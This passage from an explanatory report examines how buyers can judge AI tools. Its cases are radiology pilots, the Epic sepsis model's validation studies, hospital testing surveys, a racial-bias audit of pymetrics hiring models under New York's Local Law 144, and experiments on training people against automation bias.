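The researchers' two accounts of this study disagree about what those experts were doing. Their 2021 paper lists biopsy results as the ground truth. In an article for managers, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) write that the ground truth came from a panel looking at single mammograms. Both accounts could be partly right if biopsies supplied the correct answers and the panel supplied the human score that the tool beat. In that case the AUC of 0.93 would still be valid,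 but the lead of 0.11 would not show that the tool beats radiologists working normally.

Urbanside's own ground truth for both breast tools was weaker than the developers', because the department mostly relied on one radiologist's judgement, while the developers had used biopsies or a year of follow-up. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research showing that radiologists miss up to 12% of American breast cancers at the first mammogram. If a tool found one of those cancers during the pilot, the department could have counted the finding as an error. So the disappointing pilots don't prove that the developers' figures for the breast tools were false.

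The experts had no single standard for assessing brain tumours or bone age. Several accepted methods give different answers, and radiologists using the same method also disagree. The managers displayed one of the department's own tumour outlines and argued about its quality. One concluded that it met the standard protocol, but that the protocol itself might be poor.

### Recorded answers and how experts work

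Lebovitz and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing "know-what", the answer an expert records, such as "malignant", from "know-how", the practice that produces a sound answer. A radiologist may look up the patient's earlier scans, consider her family history, order an ultrasound and ask a colleague. The label in a training set contains only the final answer, and the tool learns to predict that answer from the image.

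This can go wrong in two ways. The answer may depend on information the tool never receives, as with the ultrasound tool, which assessed a lump from two cropped images without the patient's history. The answer may also be uncertain, in which case a high AUC means only that the tool's output matches the labels given by a particular group of experts.

However, a tool can be right without working like an expert. If biopsies and long-term follow-up confirm its cancer diagnoses, it matters little that it didn't use an earlier scan. Whether it works like an expert matters most when no later event can show whether it was right, as with estimating bone age or ranking employees. For breast cancer, better evidence of the correct diagnosis existed, but collecting it would have been expensive. One manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to find out whether a negative result was wrong.

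Three of the five tools moved forward despite problems in their pilots, and the managers' reasons depended on how the department would use each tool. The chest tool would only reorder the queue, and radiologists would still read every X-ray, so the managers could accept false alarms. But its sensitivity still mattered, because a patient it wrongly marked as normal might wait longer than before. One manager called the existing way of measuring tumours "horrible", which made even a flawed tool attractive.

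Some of the reasoning was weaker. Managers hoped that the bone age and tumour tools would save time, but the pilots had not measured speed. One manager said of the chest tool that the department chair had already given his "stamp of approval". The ultrasound pilot suggested that the tool slowed doctors down, because they had to draw boxes around each lump before the tool could assess it.

In their article for managers, Lebovitz and colleagues recommend asking the vendor what the ground truth was and why the developers chose it, then checking the answer by searching technical reports for "ground truth" or "label". They call a vendor's reluctance to discuss this a serious red flag. They also recommend that buyers ask their own experts how they would check the kind of decision the tool makes, and compare that method with the vendor's.

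The same questions apply to hiring tools. A developer may count applicants as good if they passed every interview, while the employer wants people who do the job well for years. The advice is sensible, but it comes from one hospital, and the researchers did not test whether buyers who follow it choose better tools.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, but the first signs of sepsis are vague. In 2018, Epic released a model that regularly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic already supplied patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals, so the model was easy to add, and hundreds of hospitals added it. When researchers at the University of Michigan set out to test the model, they found no published independent validation, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health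 Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

In a 2021 study, University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on about 38,500 stays at the university's own hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, or roughly 6,900. About 840 of those stays involved sepsis, so doctors and nurses would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case.

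That ratio is worse if doctors respond to every alert and count only sepsis that develops within four hours. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that they would have to make 109 evaluations to find one such patient.

A hospital also needs to know how many cases the model finds that its staff would otherwise have missed. Fierce Healthcare quotes the researchers as putting this at 7% of the cases clinicians missed, but the 7% is a share of all sepsis cases. The counts in Healthcare Innovation allow a better estimate:

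- The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.
- It missed 1,709 patients, of whom 60% received timely antibiotics anyway. The other 40%, about 680, got neither an alert nor prompt treatment.
- Clinicians were therefore late with about 860 patients, and the model flagged 183 of them, or 21%.

That is three times the quoted figure, but still only one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

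### Why Epic's figures were higher

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

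Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so its score may rise soon afterwards. This can look like a successful prediction even though the doctor learned nothing from it. The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to the one US health agencies use and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted.

A later study shows how much the timing of the scores matters. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of the original model on 77,000 adults. Over the whole hospital stay, patients with sepsis scored higher than patients without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when the test used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 53%, barely better than chance, when the test used only scores from before anyone had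 ordered a blood culture, which doctors use when they suspect a serious infection. A hospital that validated the model on whole stays could have concluded that it worked very well.

In response to the 2021 study, Epic said that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that their threshold was low and suited a team that wanted to flag more patients. But even at that low threshold the model caught only a third of cases, and the choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUC of 0.63. Epic made a better point about secrecy when it said that customers could see the model's full formula and accuracy measurements, so hospitals had more to examine than the public did. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis in a way that was not useful to hospitals or patients.

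### A better model that still needs local testing

According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's, Epic started work on a new version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The new version uses an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site and on every measure. The team included Singh and the critical 2021 study's lead author, which makes the result more convincing. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting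 sepsis.

| Version | Test | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Epic's figures | 0.76–0.83 | n/a |
| Original | Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 | 12% at 33% sensitivity |
| Original | Four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% at 60% sensitivity |
| New | Epic's figures | 0.83–0.88 | 14–20% at 60% sensitivity |
| New | Same four health systems | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% at 60% sensitivity |

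This time Epic's figures held up reasonably well, but no single figure applied to all four buyers. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases. The model did best where patients tended to arrive with sepsis already developing, and worst at specialist centres with more complicated patients.

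The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some of the hardest patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower sensitivity there from 60% to 42%. Perhaps no tool could have warned of sepsis so early, but a hospital planning its staffing should know that nearly a third of cases may come without a usable score.

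A live tool can also influence the outcomes used to evaluate it. In the study, a Sepsis-3 case required orders for antibiotics and a culture. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient who would otherwise have received neither, it can help create the case it appears to have predicted. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small.

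Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, avoided this problem with a silent test. It ran the new model for more than five months in 2024 without showing the scores to clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, then scored the same predictions against three established definitions of sepsis:

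| Definition | Main use | Cases in 198,494 visits | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health monitoring | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A seller could quote an AUC of 0.94 and a critic 0.85 for the same scores on the same patients, depending on which definition of sepsis each used. The definition with the highest AUC did not produce the fewest false alarms. At thresholds chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, 11.4% of alerts were correct under Sepsis-3 but only 6.8% under SEP-1, because SEP-1 counts far fewer patients as having sepsis.

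For Sepsis-3, the model's AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, a common sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. A separate measure of precision improved. These results are less clear than their conclusion that the model did not get significantly worse when they used only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis.

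In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. Researchers at Northwell Health pooled 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools and found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic answered that these studies mostly covered its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the new model, but the results still matter to hospitals that have yet to switch.

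A tool's accuracy does not show that it benefits patients. According to Dutta and colleagues, one study found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after alerts based on the original model were introduced. But the study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even without any lives being saved. Separate trials have examined whether doctors notice when AI is wrong by giving them deliberately wrong advice.

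### How many hospitals test their tools

The latest national figures on local testing come from the American Hospital Association's 2024 technology survey. In Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 82% of hospitals that used predictive models had tested at least a few for accuracy on their own or their health system's data, and 74% had tested at least a few for bias. A bias test might compare false alarm rates between patients of different races. Fewer hospitals had tested all or most of their models:

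| Hospitals using predictive models, 2024 | Tested all or most for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% |
| Part of a health system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% |

The overall shares of hospitals that tested their tools had risen since 2023, from 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. But among independent hospitals, the share that tested for accuracy fell from 44% to 41%, while among hospitals in health systems it rose from 66% to 76%, widening the gap from 22 points to 35.

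An earlier analysis by Nong and colleagues, in Health Affairs in 2025, attracted more attention. It used the 2023 survey and found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the trade site Healthcare Dive. These figures apparently include only hospitals that tested most or all of their models, since Chang and colleagues found that 80% had tested at least a few for accuracy in 2023. Many of the other 39% therefore did some testing.

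A different analysis of the 2024 survey, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), found that almost half of hospitals (47%) tested most or all of their models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after introducing them. A third (33%) did none of these consistently.

When asked about testing for accuracy, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that said they had tested none of their tools. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. If that person did not know whether the tools had been tested, the managers who use them may well not know the results of any test.

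The survey also counted weak tests. It had no questions about what ground truth a hospital used, what the test found or whether the hospital changed anything as a result. A hospital could repeat Epic's mistake of scoring a sepsis tool against billing codes and still truthfully report that it had tested for accuracy. The question also allowed data from the "health system", so a small hospital could answer yes after a test at a much larger one, even though the sepsis model's performance varied widely from place to place.

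### What a small hospital can afford

Nong and colleagues suggested that hospitals skip thorough testing for reasons including cost, too little technical skill, no financial reward and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Hospitals that build their own models already have people who can test them, and Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that they were more likely to do so, as were hospitals with higher profit margins.

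Even with more money, a small hospital would have few cases on which to test a tool. The two critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 Sepsis-3 cases in five and a half months, or about 50 each. If a tool caught 60% of 50 cases, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. Reducing it to five points would take about 370 cases, which one such hospital would need more than three years to collect.

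Fifty cases are still enough to reveal a serious failure. If a tool had the 60% sensitivity its seller promised, the chance of it catching as few as 17 of 50 cases, about the rate Michigan found in 2021, would be well under one in a thousand. A small hospital can also count alerts for a week or two to find out whether its nurses could keep up with them.

Testing a tool need not take a huge amount of staff time. If a hospital ran the tool silently and then asked a doctor to review the records of 100 patients with sepsis and 100 patients the tool flagged, the review would take about 67 hours at 20 minutes a record. If the sepsis group included only patients whom the hospital's doctors diagnosed at the time, it would leave out the cases they missed, which are the ones the hospital most wants a tool to find. Reviewing some patients who died or went to intensive care without a sepsis diagnosis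 would help identify those cases.

Bias is harder to test for, even at a large hospital. Michigan's four months of data in the 2026 study included 1,345 visits with sepsis, but only 45 were by Hispanic patients. An estimate of the tool's sensitivity for that group would be about as uncertain as a small hospital's estimate for all its patients. This may be one reason hospitals test for accuracy more often than for bias.

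Local training, which probably helped the new sepsis model, is also easier for large buyers. Mass General Brigham trained its copy on five months of visits, about 250,000 in all. Judging by the number of visits to its two critical access hospitals, one hospital of that size would need about 20 years to collect as many. A small hospital might manage with fewer visits, but all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had trained the model locally, so their results don't show how well it works without local training.

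Independent hospitals could share the work of testing a tool. The four health systems in that study ran the same analysis separately and combined only their results, so no patient data left any site. A group of small rural hospitals could hire one analyst to do the same, and the results would probably apply to them better than those from a university hospital. Each hospital would still have to choose its own alert threshold.

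They would also have to repeat the test from time to time. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes how sepsis alerts jumped at the start of the pandemic, even though hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations.

The number of tools to test is also growing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that hospitals using AI in 2025 applied it to an average of nine of 16 listed tasks, and that 77% of all hospitals used generative AI, mostly to write notes from recorded consultations. A hospital with one part-time analyst cannot test nine uses thoroughly every year. It would do better to start with the uses where an error could harm a patient before anyone notices, and to ask the sellers of the other tools for results from similar hospitals.

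## A hiring algorithm whose combined audit showed no bias

Employers rarely find out how rejected applicants would have done in the job, so audits of hiring software tend to measure whether it passes different groups of applicants at similar rates, which is easier to count. Researchers at pymetrics, which sells such software, published an analysis of this kind that combined applications to many employers. They found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American employment law. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined each position separately and found that Black and Asian applicants were at a clear disadvantage in many of them.

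### Four million applications to 156 employers

Pymetrics has applicants play short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a client, it collects game results from at least 50 people already doing the job and trains the model to tell them apart from random players in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. The ground truth is the client's choice of current employees, so a high score means that an applicant plays like them. The researchers had no data on whether such people do the job better.

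The data run from December 2018 to December 2022 and include 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions. On average, a position drew about 2,400 applications and the model recommended 58% of them. The researchers could not see whom the employers interviewed or hired, but they assume that recruiters seldom read the applications the model did not recommend. Pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it had no veto over the findings.

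American regulators look for "adverse impact" by calculating an impact ratio, which is each group's pass rate divided by the highest group's pass rate. A ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths guideline, can prompt an investigation if the gap is also too large to be explained by chance.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, all positions combined | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
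| Combined impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

About a tenth of the tested positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, but these positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. This is partly because a gap is easier to tell from chance at a position with many applicants. If the algorithm had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the most successful group, about 11,500 more of their applications would have passed, or 7% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figure is about 29,300, or 4%.

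Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The article's headline includes "over 25% of Black applicants tainted by bias", but the 25.9% figure is a share of applications, not applicants. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions, and equal pass rates would have changed the outcome of fewer than a third of their applications to those positions.

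The number of affected positions is uncertain. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated it. They also corrected for testing hundreds of positions at once, since some will show a gap by chance. Without that correction, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136. But nearly two-thirds of the applicants who gave a country lived outside the United States, so American law may not cover some of these positions. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, raised this objection to earlier research in an interview with Smith (2026), *Q&A*, but it also applies to her own study. Adverse impact is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove illegal discrimination.

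Nobody knows what caused the gaps. Bana suspects that some behaviour in the games is a proxy for race. One game measures willingness to take risks by having people pop balloons, and someone who has been poor may play it more cautiously. She adds that the employees used as examples were probably not very diverse. Pymetrics did try to remove bias from each model before use, and an earlier study that it paid for confirmed this for seven models. But a model that treats groups equally in its development data can still treat them unequally among later applicants, much as a sepsis model can do well on its developer's data and badly at a particular hospital.

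### How combining employers hides a gap

Suppose two employers use the same software. Employer A passes most applicants and employer B passes few.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 2's rate ÷ group 1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Combined | 48 of 100 (48%) | 52 of 100 (52%) | 1.08 |

At both employers, group 2's pass rate is less than four-fifths of group 1's, yet group 2 comes out slightly ahead in the combined figures. Most of group 2 applied to employer A, which passes 64% of its applicants, while most of group 1 applied to employer B, which passes 36%, so the combined rates mainly reflect where people applied. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

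With so few applicants, neither employer's gap would be statistically significant. The test statistic, z, is 1.67 at each, below the usual threshold of 1.96. An auditor can still get a clear answer without merging the employers' applicants, by comparing the groups within each employer and then averaging the gaps. Here both gaps are 20 percentage points, and their average has a z of 2.36, which is significant.

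In the combined pymetrics data, Black applicants were still behind, but not by enough to cross the guideline. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* uses the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Bana told Smith that a similar example was "roughly the pattern we found", but the published figures fit dilution better. Only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so few can have strongly favored Black applicants. The gaps in the worst positions were mostly hidden by averaging them with hundreds of milder ones. Even grouping positions by occupation hid the gaps, except in architecture and engineering.

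### Applicants whom every model rejected

A combined audit also leaves out what happens to one person who applies to several employers. Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them, so a second employer's model scores the same results. Different companies shared 42 of the models, so in some cases the same model scores the applicant again.

Of the roughly 35,700 people who made four applications, 10% received no recommendation. Of those who made ten, 4% received none, though that is only about 20 of 522 people. If each position rejected 42% of its applicants independently of the others, about 3% of people who made four applications would receive no recommendation, as would about 0.02% of those who made ten.

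The researchers also ran the stored results of 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant would have received at least 52 recommendations, so no one would have been rejected by every model. But people don't apply for every kind of job. When the researchers included only models linked to the jobs each person had sought, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

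This is good evidence that the models agree with each other, but not that they are wrong. A weak applicant should do badly at several employers even if each one judges carefully and independently, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, and rejections followed the pattern expected from independent decisions. However, those applications were designed to be equally appealing, so the firms had few weak applicants to agree on.

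### What New York's bias audits measure

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen applicants or choose people for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city. The vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it happened.

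The auditor has to calculate pass rates, or comparable rates for tools that produce scores, and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The audit does not cover age or disability. It also does not measure accuracy, so a tool that picked applicants at random would do very well. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although laws against discrimination still apply. Unlike the European Union's rules for employers, the law also does not require anyone to supervise the tool.

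The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Black women submitted about 1.6% of the applications in the pymetrics data. An auditor could have left them out if the 2% is a share of all applications, including those from people who gave no race or sex. Yet 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against them, a higher share than for any other group in the study.

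An employer may rely on an audit that includes other employers' data if it is using the tool for the first time or has given the auditor data from its own use. The employers don't have to be hiring for the same type of position, so a bank could screen analysts with a tool audited mostly on data from warehouse applicants. In the invented example, employer B could give the auditor its 100 records, publish the combined rates of 48% and 52%, and comply with these rules while passing group 2 at half the rate of group 1. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's sample calculation appears to merge all the data this way. But DCWP describes its requirements as minimums, so an auditor may report each position separately.

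Employers also have some room to decide that the law doesn't cover them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. A company can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. That claim would be hard to defend if the software removes applicants before a recruiter sees them, but someone has to check whether it does.

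### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called its system "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

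DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 line about hiring tools never reached the department. Better call routing would help only a little, because DCWP asks people who complain to name the tool and describe the notice they received, and an applicant whose employer illegally gave no notice is unlikely to know that a tool was used. Rejected applicants also can't see anyone else's results, so they can't tell when an impact ratio is low.

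In testimony about automation, DCWP said it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for its lack of expertise. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview companies and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Inspectors would learn more from records of who passed and who didn't, since a company can choose what to demonstrate.

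Enforcement may now become stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), DCWP has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, and algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

### What a hiring manager should request

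A published audit summary must give the number of applicants and the pass rate in each category, the source of the data, and the number of people whose category is unknown. If most are unknown, as in the pymetrics data, or the figures come from many employers, a manager should ask for more information before relying on the ratios. Bana told Smith that when buyers read that a product has passed an audit, "you tend to take that finding at face value". Some of the managers who said in the July 2026 poll that their company had tested its AI for bias may have relied only on a combined audit.

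The most useful addition is a table of pass rates for each position at the manager's company, based on the company's own score threshold, with the number of applicants in every group. Some positions will have too few applicants for a firm answer. An auditor needs about 175 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 60% and 45% at the usual 5% significance level. For positions with fewer applicants, the auditor can measure the gap within each position and average those gaps across positions, as in the example.

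The manager should also ask which employees the vendor used as examples to build the model, who chose them and why. If a sales director picked 50 favourites from one office, the software may be selecting more people like them.

None of this would reveal whether the tool rejects good applicants. Bana recommends regularly letting a random selection of applicants through the first stage to see how they do. The model rejects about 1,000 people for an average pymetrics position. The employer could interview 50 of them, chosen at random, along with 50 the model recommended, without telling the interviewers who was in which group. At half an hour each, the 50 extra interviews would take 25 hours. If the interviewers wanted to advance about as many people from each group, the tool would be doing little more than shortening the list. Interviewers make mistakes too, so the employer should also compare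 how hires from each group perform after a year.

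## Training people by showing them the machine's mistakes

Managers can use a local test or a position-by-position audit to measure how often a tool is wrong, but staff still have to notice when it is wrong about the case in front of them. One way to prepare them is to let them see the tool fail during training. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this in the 2000s by comparing people who had seen a machine make mistakes with people who had only heard that it could.

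### A spacecraft and a fallible assistant

Participants supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure and temperature in range automatically, but occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, displayed a diagnosis and listed the steps to handle the fault. Participants could send the suggested repair order at once, or first check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings. They also had to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared, so checking took time away from other work.

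Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could see from the computer's log what each person had looked at. They worked out which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, then calculated the share that the participant had opened. Someone who opened three out of four scored 0.75. This measures complacency directly, because it compares people's checking with what the task requires and doesn't rely on how careful they say they are.

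The first of these experiments to appear in a journal, in 2008, had 24 participants. During training, one group saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the other was only told that it could fail. In the test that followed, those who had seen failures checked the aid's diagnoses significantly more thoroughly. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that when the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, five participants (21%) followed it. These five tended to have checked little all along. Five errors are too few to show whether the training prevented any, because unless all five people came from the same group, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

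### People learn about the failure they saw

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested a different kind of failure. They warned 24 engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training. The experimenters gave feedback after each round so that these students would know what they had overlooked.

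In the 100-minute test, the aid handled 11 of 14 faults correctly. It raised no alarm for the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th. At the first missed alarm, 80% of the students who had only heard a warning (8 of 10) failed to react before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had seen missed alarms in training (2 of 11). The effect was large, but the groups were very small.

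By the second missed alarm, the gap had almost gone, at 22% against 18%. The students who had only heard a warning had now experienced a missed alarm themselves, and they seem to have learned about as much from it as the others had from the training.

Neither group became much better at catching a wrong diagnosis. At the end of the test, 17 of the 23 remaining students (74%) sent the wrong repair order, split almost evenly between the two groups. By then every student had seen the aid miss two faults, which was good reason to doubt it, but the students seem to have doubted its alarms and not its diagnoses.

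| Failure seen in training | Watching the system when there was no alarm | Checking the aid's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | No more than the comparison group | More than the comparison group |
| Missed alarms | 19 readings a minute, against 14 | No difference |

The first row comes from an earlier Berlin experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe. They conclude that training should include failures of each of a tool's main functions. For example, nurses who have only seen a sepsis tool raise false alerts may learn to question its alerts but still make as many errors of omission, because they haven't learned to look for patients it never flags.

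The students' checking habits predicted their errors better than their training did. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, when the aid was still working perfectly, compared with 49% for those who missed it. A manager could find out who needs help before anything goes wrong by looking at how thoroughly staff check a tool's correct recommendations.

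### How long the effect of one failure lasts

Manzey and colleagues later tested whether a single early failure would still protect people after a run of good advice. They recruited 88 engineering students, and half of them saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. In every session, the aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one at the end.

*Misuse of automation*, an earlier report on the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, adds that the students first had to pass a 45-minute test of finding faults without the aid. They could therefore check its diagnoses, and the researchers had warned them always to do so.

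| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| All | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The difference between 9 and 2 is barely statistically significant. An exact test, which suits small numbers better than the test the researchers used, gives a p-value of 0.049. A repeat of the experiment would need nearly 70 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size.

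Almost all of the difference also comes from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, two students who had seen an early failure followed the wrong advice, compared with three who had not seen one. These numbers are too small to show that the protection wears off, but they provide little evidence that it lasts two hours, let alone a year.

The log is more encouraging. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened an average of 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and the gap lasted throughout. Their trust fell sharply after the failure but recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. A trust survey at that point would have suggested that the effect of seeing the failure had worn off, even though the students were still checking almost all the necessary readings.

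Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. When the researchers stopped the simulation at that moment and asked what the readings had been, four of the five couldn't say correctly. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow on their screen had been much too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

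An earlier experiment in the same paper found this too. Of 18 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the necessary readings. People who caught the error spent much longer on each reading that didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. A company that requires managers to tick a box for each source they consult would record both groups as equally careful. It would learn more by occasionally asking managers what a source contained.

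### Instructions and accountability

In the United States, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had already tried to reduce automation bias by telling people about it. Their experiments used simulated flight tasks in which an aid sometimes failed to report an event or gave a wrong instruction. In a 2000 study, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error.

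A plausible reason for the difference is that people remember an instruction to check the aid's advice when advice appears on the screen, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid gives none. That would also explain why missed alarms in training helped the Berlin students so much, since they learned to keep watching when the aid gave no alarm.

The same researchers had more success with accountability. In another experiment published in 2000, people who knew they would have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than people who were not accountable. In an earlier study of professional pilots, making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Those who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

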